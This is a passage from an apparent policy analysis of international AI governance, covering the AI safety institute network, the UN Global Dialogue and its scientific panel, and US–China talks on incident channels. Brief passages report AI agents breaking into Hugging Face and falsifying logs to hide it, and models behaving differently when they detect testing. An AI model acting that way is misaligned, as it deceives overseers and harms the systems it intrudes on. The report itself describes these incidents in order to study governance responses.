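Countries could join the network without much of an institute. In August 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) listed institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada, besides the European office. Three months later, four countries not on that list, Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea, became founding members. Joining the network is therefore a weaker sign of commitment than the cost of staffing an institute would suggest.

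Fort compares groups of different sizes that might write safety standards together. The Seoul signatories would have plenty of expertise and could respond quickly to new developments, but other countries would have less reason to accept the standards. A group open to all countries would be slow and short of expertise but widely trusted. Adding China to the Seoul group falls in between, and Fort thinks it would suit standards that build mutual confidence, such as plans for responding to incidents. The institutes chose the quickest of the three arrangements. Velasco and colleagues warn that China might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the network. China presented its own counterpart, an association of research institutions, during the Paris summit and has remained outside the network.

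In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute took over as its coordinator. The network's members and much of its work stayed the same, although some datasets on international organisations might record the change as the end of one body and the start of another. The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to remain a member.

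### The joint tests

The members have run three joint testing exercises whose results are public.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | General knowledge, accuracy when answering from a supplied text, and performance in several languages | Small differences in method can change a model's score |
| First half of 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages, for harms such as crime and breaches of privacy | Safeguards were often weaker outside English, and automatic graders did not always agree with human ones |
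| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models, acting as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Settings such as the number of attempts allowed affect the results, and testers have to read the agents' full records to interpret them |

These are findings about how to test, as the institutes intended. Before two governments can rely on each other's results, they need to know that a model which fails in Singapore would also fail in London. In the first exercise they could not assume this, even with the same model and the same questions. The language tests also drew on language skills that a single institute rarely has. Kenya could check answers in Kiswahili and Singapore in Malay, and both could notice where a translated question no longer made sense. An English-speaking team using an automatic grader might have missed these problems.

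None of the exercises was meant to establish whether a new frontier model was safe to release. The first two used models that anyone could already download. Individual institutes test models before release under separate agreements with companies. The British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI this way in late 2024, but the network as a whole has no such access. Countries such as Australia and Kenya therefore learn better methods from membership, but little about the next model before their citizens start using it.

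The exercises will also date quickly. An AI agent in July 2025 could handle much shorter tasks than the best systems could a year later. The second safety report found that models had become more likely to behave differently when they could tell they were being tested, so even a carefully standardised test becomes less reliable if models learn to recognise it. The institutes can keep revising their methods, but they need to do so faster than international standards bodies, which Fort notes typically revise a standard every five years.

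### Did technical work last better than declarations?

A declaration is a single event, so its lifespan cannot fairly be compared with that of a regular report. Whether governments did what they jointly promised in 2023 and 2024 is more informative. At Bletchley they promised a scientific report, which has since had three main editions. In Seoul they promised a network, which has met, run tests and continued after a change of American government. They also promised thresholds for severe risk in Seoul, but never produced them.

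The first two tasks had people assigned to carry them out. Bengio had a commission and a staff, and the institutes had budgets and engineers. The ministers who wanted thresholds took on the work collectively without making anyone responsible for it, and the next host had other priorities. This explanation suggests that a summit does best when it gives a task to someone whose job continues after the summit ends.

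However, agreeing on thresholds was also a harder task. Setting a threshold for severe risk raises the question of what a company must do on reaching it, and several governments did not want to answer that. A well-funded working group might have failed too. Three promises are far too few to tell whether the lack of such a group or the difficulty of the task explains the failure, and the report and the network receive attention partly because they lasted.

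Both successes also depend heavily on Britain. It commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat and coordinates the network. Both have outlasted the British government that started them, which lost office in July 2024, but neither has yet had to operate without British funding.

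## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN General Assembly opened its Global Dialogue to all 193 member states, whereas the host of an AI summit decides who attends and the institute network has ten members. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that earlier international AI governance initiatives left out 118 countries.

### From an advisory body to a resolution

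In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked a group of experts how countries might govern AI together. A year later the group recommended an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, but left open how often the dialogue would meet, who would take part and what it would produce.

Governments negotiated the details of the Dialogue for much of 2025 and settled on a weaker version than the experts had wanted, with one meeting a year instead of two. They also excluded military AI and argued over how much companies and campaigners could take part. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format" and note that it received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on donations and the staff of existing UN bodies. The General Assembly adopted the resolution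 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The United States let the resolution pass. It had little reason to force a vote, since the dialogue could not draft rules, but it soon made its opposition to UN authority clear. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States objected at a Security Council debate in September, the day before the dialogue's formal launch. Axios (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

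Companies and campaigners had a larger role than some drafts of the resolution had suggested. They spoke on both days of the first session, and the UN invited them to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions.

### Two days in Geneva

The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counts delegations from 163 countries, though some accounts claimed that all 193 member states took part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, universities, campaign groups and other organisations attended.

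Prepared statements took up much of the time. Each country had three minutes, or five if its head of state spoke, and the microphone then switched off automatically, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript. Governments had two hours for these statements on the first day, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and another hour and a half on the second. That is enough for 70 three-minute speeches, while 163 would take over eight hours. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that the chair apologised to the countries still waiting when time ran out. They could email their statements to the organisers instead.

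Camelli and de Mooij had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The four thematic discussions offered some relief from these. However, the discussions on AI's opportunities and on the divide between rich and poor countries took place at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them.

Neither the United States nor China sent a minister. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty, Tanner and colleagues report. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke about AI divides. He wanted the UN to remain the main channel for cooperation and said countries had a right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

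A more senior official, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, had spoken for China at the launch in New York (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). The drop in rank is only weak evidence of declining interest, because the launch coincided with the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, when senior officials are in New York anyway.

Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge for companies and a fund to give poorer countries skills, data and computing power. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, said frontier AI was reaching capabilities that nobody could have imagined a few weeks earlier, and Germany announced plans for a national AI safety and security institute. Britain, which had started the summits on frontier AI, did not specifically mention frontier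 AI. Its minister described aid projects, such as AI tools in African languages. The minister also wanted the UN to help build a common evidence base, maintain principles for trustworthy AI and give countries access to support and expertise.

### What the co-chairs recorded

The session's formal outcome was a summary by its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. In April, López had spoken of producing tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The summary instead identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", set out in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These areas only partly match the session's four themes.

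| Theme | Topics taken from the resolution | Convergence that the co-chairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | AI is promising if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models | Poorer countries need sustained investment, skills and access to technology |
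| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility of national approaches | National approaches should be inclusive and work together |
| Human rights | Respect for rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights matter throughout an AI system's life, especially the protection of children |

(The co-chairs combined the point about national approaches with a broader one, that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.)

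On the third theme, the co-chairs reported agreement on making rules compatible but none on making systems safe. Delegates did discuss safety, since Tammsaar said in his closing speech that they had talked about a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards. They may have disagreed about these, or too few may have spoken about them for the co-chairs to claim convergence.

### What 1,500 submissions can show

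Before the session, the co-chairs spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments also discussed the plans in New York, where the EU (2026) commented on each theme at an informal meeting in May.

Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked highly. Tanner and colleagues give the order of the priorities but not the scores or the number of submissions from each group, so the size of the difference between governments and the other groups is unclear.

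Comparing the groups separately was sensible because governments would have made up less than 13% of submissions even if all 193 had sent one each. A single combined ranking would have mainly reflected everyone else's views.

The larger problem is that the respondents selected themselves. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30% of interested organisations consider safety the top priority and are four times as likely as the others to write in. They would send about 63% of the submissions, and safety would come first although most organisations ranked something else higher. A large difference in motivation can therefore reverse a result, and collecting more submissions would not correct this.

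"Safety" can also mean different things. A children's charity worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about losing control of frontier AI could both rank it first but want quite different policies. A government that ranks capacity-building first may be asking for what it thinks the UN can deliver, rather than stating what worries it most.

The finding about governments is more credible than the one about the other groups because independent evidence supports it. The Group of 77 (2026), which has 134 members, told the session in a joint statement with China that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". Indonesia's minister summarised her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Since the group's members make up more than two thirds of the UN, even a representative survey of governments would probably have put capacity-building first. That average is weak evidence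 of the priorities of the few states with frontier developers.

### The scientific panel

The resolution that created the dialogue also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Guterres invited applications and chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The United States and China, despite their lead in computing power, can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats between them. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

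The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The panel had its preliminary report ready by 1 July, less than five months after the appointments. The report covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to human rights and child development. On frontier AI, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between flattery by chatbots and severe harm to users' mental health.

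Song Haitao, who presented the work on governance, told delegates that the panel could hardly measure how governance affects a company or a country. It also lacked evidence from poorer countries. These are serious gaps for a body meant to inform a discussion of governance, because the panel can describe risks better than it can compare policies for reducing them. One of its next briefs will examine how well different policy instruments work.

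Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, saying that doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel handed over its report with the words "Please act". Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press on 8 July that the preliminary report had not established the panel's independence.

The panel could not have shaped the first session's agenda. The UN had already published four proposed themes and was taking applications to co-chair them until 28 May, more than a month before the panel's report. The four themes include all seven topics in the resolution. The UN said that the consultation was shaping the themes, but the consultation seems to have changed little, since the themes in Geneva were the four the UN had proposed.

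Delegates cited the report's evidence selectively. The Group of 77 said the report confirmed many of developing countries' long-standing concerns, and focused on the concentration of computing power and expertise. Some of the experts at a closed meeting later in July thought the report had taken the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building and into safety. They also saw growing agreement on AI's risks between this report and the International AI Safety Report. Because Bengio led both, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

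### Should every country have a seat?

Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, told delegates that the organisation's unparalleled advantage was "the legitimacy of its universality". Camelli and de Mooij accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that rules made there would reflect the power of a few countries and companies, while the effects of AI cross every border. More than 150 countries have none of the large computing centres used for AI.

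Several of those countries made their own case. "We are not here to be a footnote," said the minister from the Maldives, who asked the countries at the frontier to build a bridge and not a wall. Malawi's minister said his country had to choose between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind, because it lacked the means to meet the standards expected of it. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the dialogue as a rare opportunity when other routes to international cooperation are closing.

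A country can be harmed by the failure of an AI system it had no part in building, which is a good reason to listen to it. But a country that also needs electricity, internet connections and trained staff may not use the opportunity to discuss frontier systems. The Group of 77 proposed four areas for future work, none of which was frontier safety: capacity-building, voluntary financing, practical partnerships and better coordination within the UN.

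Velasco and colleagues had anticipated this problem when they proposed a core group for the summits, and Fort had similar doubts about bodies open to every country. The co-chairs' summary supports their concern.

Even a plan by supporters of the dialogue gives frontier safety a fairly small place. Camelli and de Mooij want the dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes, one of which would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The other five would cover false information, access to computing, AI in public services, compatible regulations and the UN's own institutions. Governments would negotiate the annexes, although they designed the dialogue to exclude negotiation. The plan might lead to rules, but only if governments first agreed to change that format.

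Narrowing the agenda would not remove the American objection. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration does not want international organisations to write standards that rivals such as Russia and China could shape. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". A universal forum devoted to frontier safety would still give Russia and China seats, and would probably worry the administration more because it would deal directly with American companies.

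The UN's wide membership suits it to spreading scientific findings and helping governments build expertise, which it can do without American leadership. It can do much less about testing frontier models, which requires the cooperation of the countries and companies that have them.

### China's proposed organisation

China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies later that year. Within two weeks of the Geneva session, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai, where it will probably have its headquarters. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026) contains an invitation to all countries.

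China presents the organisation as compatible with the UN's work. Several experts at the July meeting doubted its significance, noting that it had no Western signatories and few African ones. They considered it more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments.

They may be underestimating the Chinese organisation in Shanghai. Formal organisations rarely end in their first decade, whereas the UN dialogue has no mandate beyond May 2027. The Shanghai organisation also concentrates on helping countries develop their own AI, which governments ranked as their top priority in the UN consultation. If China pays for computing centres and training while the UN waits for voluntary donations, poorer countries could reasonably give the Shanghai organisation more of their attention. It would compete with the UN dialogue mainly on development, because its supporters have said much less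 about testing frontier models.

The United States is also building its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. It had 24 signatories by the end of June. El Salvador, one of the newest, co-chaired the UN session less than two weeks later. Governments evidently see no contradiction in joining several of these bodies, but small foreign ministries have few people to send to them.

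### The second session

The dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside an annual UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs. They have 199 days to prepare, compared with 248 for López and Tammsaar. Guterres will have left office by then, so they will also work with a new secretary-general.

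The panel's next annual report will inform the session. If the panel's briefs on child safety, the environment and policy instruments come out early enough, governments could this time read some of its work before choosing what to discuss. Tammsaar wants countries to bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles.

Ryder hopes the dialogue will become an annual place to take stock. If the United States opposed a third session, a majority in the General Assembly could outvote it, as a majority did when the Assembly appointed the panel.

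## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Most of the world's frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. Because their talks are bilateral, the two governments can discuss a topic or start negotiating without a third country's agreement, but they have found it hard to hold a second meeting.

### Geneva, May 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

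The Americans wanted to discuss how each government assessed and managed the risks of advanced AI. They had told reporters beforehand that they would not discuss joint research or negotiate over American policies. In Geneva they also complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance. On the day of the talks, the Biden administration announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars.

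The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another session. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing that August and discussed further work on AI safety. But Biden had already withdrawn from the presidential election, and Chinese officials had little reason to start a series of talks with an administration that had five months left. The talks lapsed without either government ending them.

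The most concrete result of that period was the two presidents' agreement in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

### A new start in 2026

Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington in September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) mentions several trade initiatives from the two summits, including a Board of Trade to agree tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

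Officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, a few days before the second summit. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for trade talks that also covered AI. China's commerce ministry called this session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva meeting. He Lifeng and Bessent are more senior than the delegates in Geneva, but neither runs an office that tests AI models.

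After the New York session, Bessent said the two sides would meet again in Shenzhen in November, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). He wanted an emergency hotline and a common understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control. Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel days later. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times.

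China's plans for November appear in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which carries an account by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media outlet linked to the Chinese state broadcaster. People involved on the Chinese side told the outlet that time had been very short in September, so they would take up specifics at the next session. The account suggests three subjects:

- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
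- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to;
- how to involve China fully in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the United States planned to compare methods for testing models before release and to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

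Both agendas cover incidents, but the Chinese one goes further. A reporting deadline with consequences for missing it would be a rule, and two governments discussing one in detail would be close to negotiating. Yuyuan Tantian does not formally speak for the government, though, so its account may reflect what Beijing wanted readers to expect more than what Chinese officials planned to ask for.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed a bigger step in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, suggesting that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system. This would shift the talks from warnings after an accident to duties that might prevent one.

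### Shenzhen and the missing session

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Trump spoke of expanding cooperation on farm products, energy and AI. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a constructive and stable relationship. According to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and the American government had not yet published its own account.

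The understanding on military AI, which Bessent described on CNBC the next day, is vague about its scope. Rediff (2026) quotes him saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first limit covers every military decision, the second only major ones. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The Chinese account did not mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The White House did put the much narrower nuclear pledge of 2024 in writing.

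The second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but by early December neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Officials could have met quietly, though this would be unusual, since Xinhua reported the September talks almost immediately. By contrast, a new working group on agriculture, another part of the trade consultations, met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced this the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

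The agriculture group finished its meeting a day before Washington announced plans for new tariffs on China. The AI session was due two days after the announcement. The tariffs may have led to a postponement, though there is no direct evidence of this.

A delay would not necessarily break the September agreement. According to 聯合新聞網, the two sides had promised another round by the end of the year, so a December session would be on time. Either government could also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, especially since Bessent was present. But two leaders cannot compare testing methods in part of an afternoon, and the specifics that Chinese officials put off in September would remain undiscussed.

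### What an incident channel needs

If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A warning through the US–China channel could help, but only if it arrived before Chinese officials decided how to respond.

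First, the developer has to notice the accident and report it to its own government. Noticing may be difficult. According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in July falsified logs to hide what they had done. Reporting is only partly compulsory. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. There is no general federal requirement. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but it wrote those rules mainly for organisations that are attacked, so they may not cover a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system.

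Fifteen days is far too long to wait for a report if Chinese engineers have already found the intruder. California's reports also go to a state emergency office, which is not a party to the channel. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow and that his state could go first in building trust and rules. California cannot speak for the United States in a crisis, but a federal office could use the state's reports if the two agreed on how to pass them on quickly.

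Next, the two governments need a threshold for when to warn each other. Experts already disagree about whether harmless unauthorised access should count. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks about other cases, such as a stolen model or a market crash. If the threshold is low, staff receive so many alerts that they may overlook an important one. If it is high, they might first use the line during a crisis. As a compromise, the governments could grade incidents, as Yuyuan Tantian suggests. They could then exchange a list of minor ones every month and report severe ones at once. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should quickly hear of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

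Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expects that running the line would also take dedicated technical staff at each end, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. They would need to be able to understand a technical warning at any hour and know which official to contact. That official would also have to be willing to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

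Finally, a useful warning contains sensitive information. It might describe how an agent got past its safeguards, or a software flaw it exploited, and the receiving government could use either. A company that expects its reports to reach Beijing may leave out details. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect such information. They could agree on a short standard message that lists the affected networks, the time of the accident and whether the developer has stopped the agent. This would leave out most of the sensitive information, but might not be enough to convince a suspicious recipient that the incident was an accident.

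| Requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies report at home | In part, under a California law and Chinese rules on cyber incidents |
| Agreed threshold | None made public |
| Named offices and staff | None made public |
| Protection of sensitive information | None made public |

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That line was a teleprinter link. Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum in June 1963 that specified the cable route and the equipment, and the link was working ten weeks later. By contrast, neither government had said publicly who would answer the other's alert ten weeks after the September summit. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 1963 link did not depend on reports from companies. It only had to carry messages between two leaders, who could decide for themselves what was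 worth sending.

### Chips, tariffs and global rules

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover Chinese organisations that rent computing power from data centres abroad, TechRadar reports. The Treasury and the State Department helped draft them, according to The Straits Times, so Bessent leads both the AI dialogue with China and one of the departments behind measures that Chinese officials object to. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter.

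A week earlier, a China Daily editorial had complained that Washington was inconsistent because it promoted cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. Bessent sees no contradiction and argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. This is much the same disagreement as in Geneva. Chinese officials regard access to chips as part of any discussion of AI, while American officials want to discuss risks but not chips.

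The tariffs could do more damage, because the AI talks depend on the trade consultations for their meetings. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. China asked for a return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond.

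The two governments also disagree about global rules. They were closer in 2024, when the United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, with China's support, and then backed a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries. Trump has since rejected international control. VOA reports that at the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". He also warned that people must be very careful in managing its bad elements, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

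Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi the same week. He may see no conflict, since an agreement with Xi alone gives no international body authority over American companies. Still, he would have to accept some control for the guardrails to have any point. The American broadcaster NPR describes the announcement as a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the race, and connects it with growing technology outages in the United States.

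China's government, by contrast, supports global governance of AI. Xi said in Shenzhen that countries should deepen cooperation on AI and the digital economy, according to Sky News Arabia. But influential Chinese experts don't want governance to slow development. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays calling for more caution in developing AI. Days later, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of the national AI advisory committee, told the forum that development comes first. He would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals.

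The Chinese experts acknowledged the dangers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thinks AI has already begun to help design and train its successors, but he prefers continuous monitoring of models to slower development. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. They also welcomed cooperation with the United States on safety risks. None of them spoke for the government, though Gao's position brings him close to it.

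Trump rules out global regulation, American officials do not want to bargain over chips, and Chinese advisers oppose slower AI development. That leaves incident warnings and methods for testing models, which are roughly what Bessent proposed to discuss.

### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, the former US security official who thinks September's limited results may be near the maximum possible, blames the closeness of the race. He told a panel, as VOA reported, that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that hopes to overtake its rival soon has little reason to accept limits now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump has more freedom to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead.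 If so, talks could become harder for an American president to justify as China catches up.

Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, is also doubtful. He told The Straits Times that summits will not change the American decision to compete with China.

Others see modest talks as a way to build confidence. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) accepted that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but thought its working groups might keep disputes from escalating. Sisson expects that even a small agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each government to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

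McGuire holds both views, which are compatible and differ mainly in their predictions about what will happen later. Talks build confidence if each side learns something it could not have learned from the news, preferably something awkward for the other side to admit. An American or Chinese account of an accident that no journalist had discovered would be good evidence of this. Governments can repeat general statements about human control for years without coming to trust each other more.

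### What a few months can show about durability

By early December the new dialogue was about two and a half months old. Suppose half of all new dialogues are sturdy, with a 2% chance of lapsing each month, and half are fragile, with a 10% monthly chance. After two and a half months, 95% of the sturdy ones and 77% of the fragile ones would still exist. Lasting that long raises the probability that a dialogue is sturdy from 50% to only 55%.

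Whether the second session takes place on time is more informative. If sturdy dialogues miss the date one time in five and fragile ones three times in five, a missed session would lower the 55% to about 29%, while a session held on time would raise it to about 71%. All these rates are illustrative. The 2024 Geneva talks never had a second session, but they are only one case.

The 2026 talks have at least survived some trouble. Trump and Xi went ahead with their Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip controls. But this is evidence that the two presidents want to keep meeting, which they might do whether or not their officials discuss AI.

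The dialogue depends unusually heavily on Trump and Xi. Bessent said that it began "at President Trump's direction", and Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times. Trump leaves office in January 2029. Biden and Xi also started their talks at a summit, and those talks did not survive the change of president. Support from the top makes it easier to start a dialogue and to get ministries to cooperate. Frequent summits also give officials deadlines, but few pairs of rival leaders keep meeting often for long. Trump and Xi will have met four times in 2026 if Xi attends the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says he will, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

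The dialogue could become less dependent on the presidents if each government appointed a few officials to permanent posts running the incident channel. These officials would have a reason to test the line and call their counterparts even in a year without a summit. Appointing them would not require a treaty or any concession on chips. The governments could also do so before the new US Congress meets in January, when William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls.

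## A few fast-moving companies: what concentration and speed do to a dialogue

Officials who run an incident channel can warn another government only about accidents they know of, and the developer usually knows first. Ministers also depend on a handful of companies to learn what the newest models can do, and those companies release several new models between summits.

### Who builds frontier AI

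The number of companies that build frontier AI depends on the definition of "frontier", but most counts fall between five and ten. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

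Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
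| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly 36% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the whole world. The two numbers come from different publications and may not be exactly comparable.

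Fewer companies own AI chips than use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a government that wants to know who is training a large model could also ask the companies that own the chips.

In 2026, the UN's scientific panel put the American share of computing power at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. These figures match those that Epoch AI found in May 2025, so they are probably about a year and a half old. China is unlikely to catch up soon by making its own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output for 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

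### A short guest list and a shortage of facts

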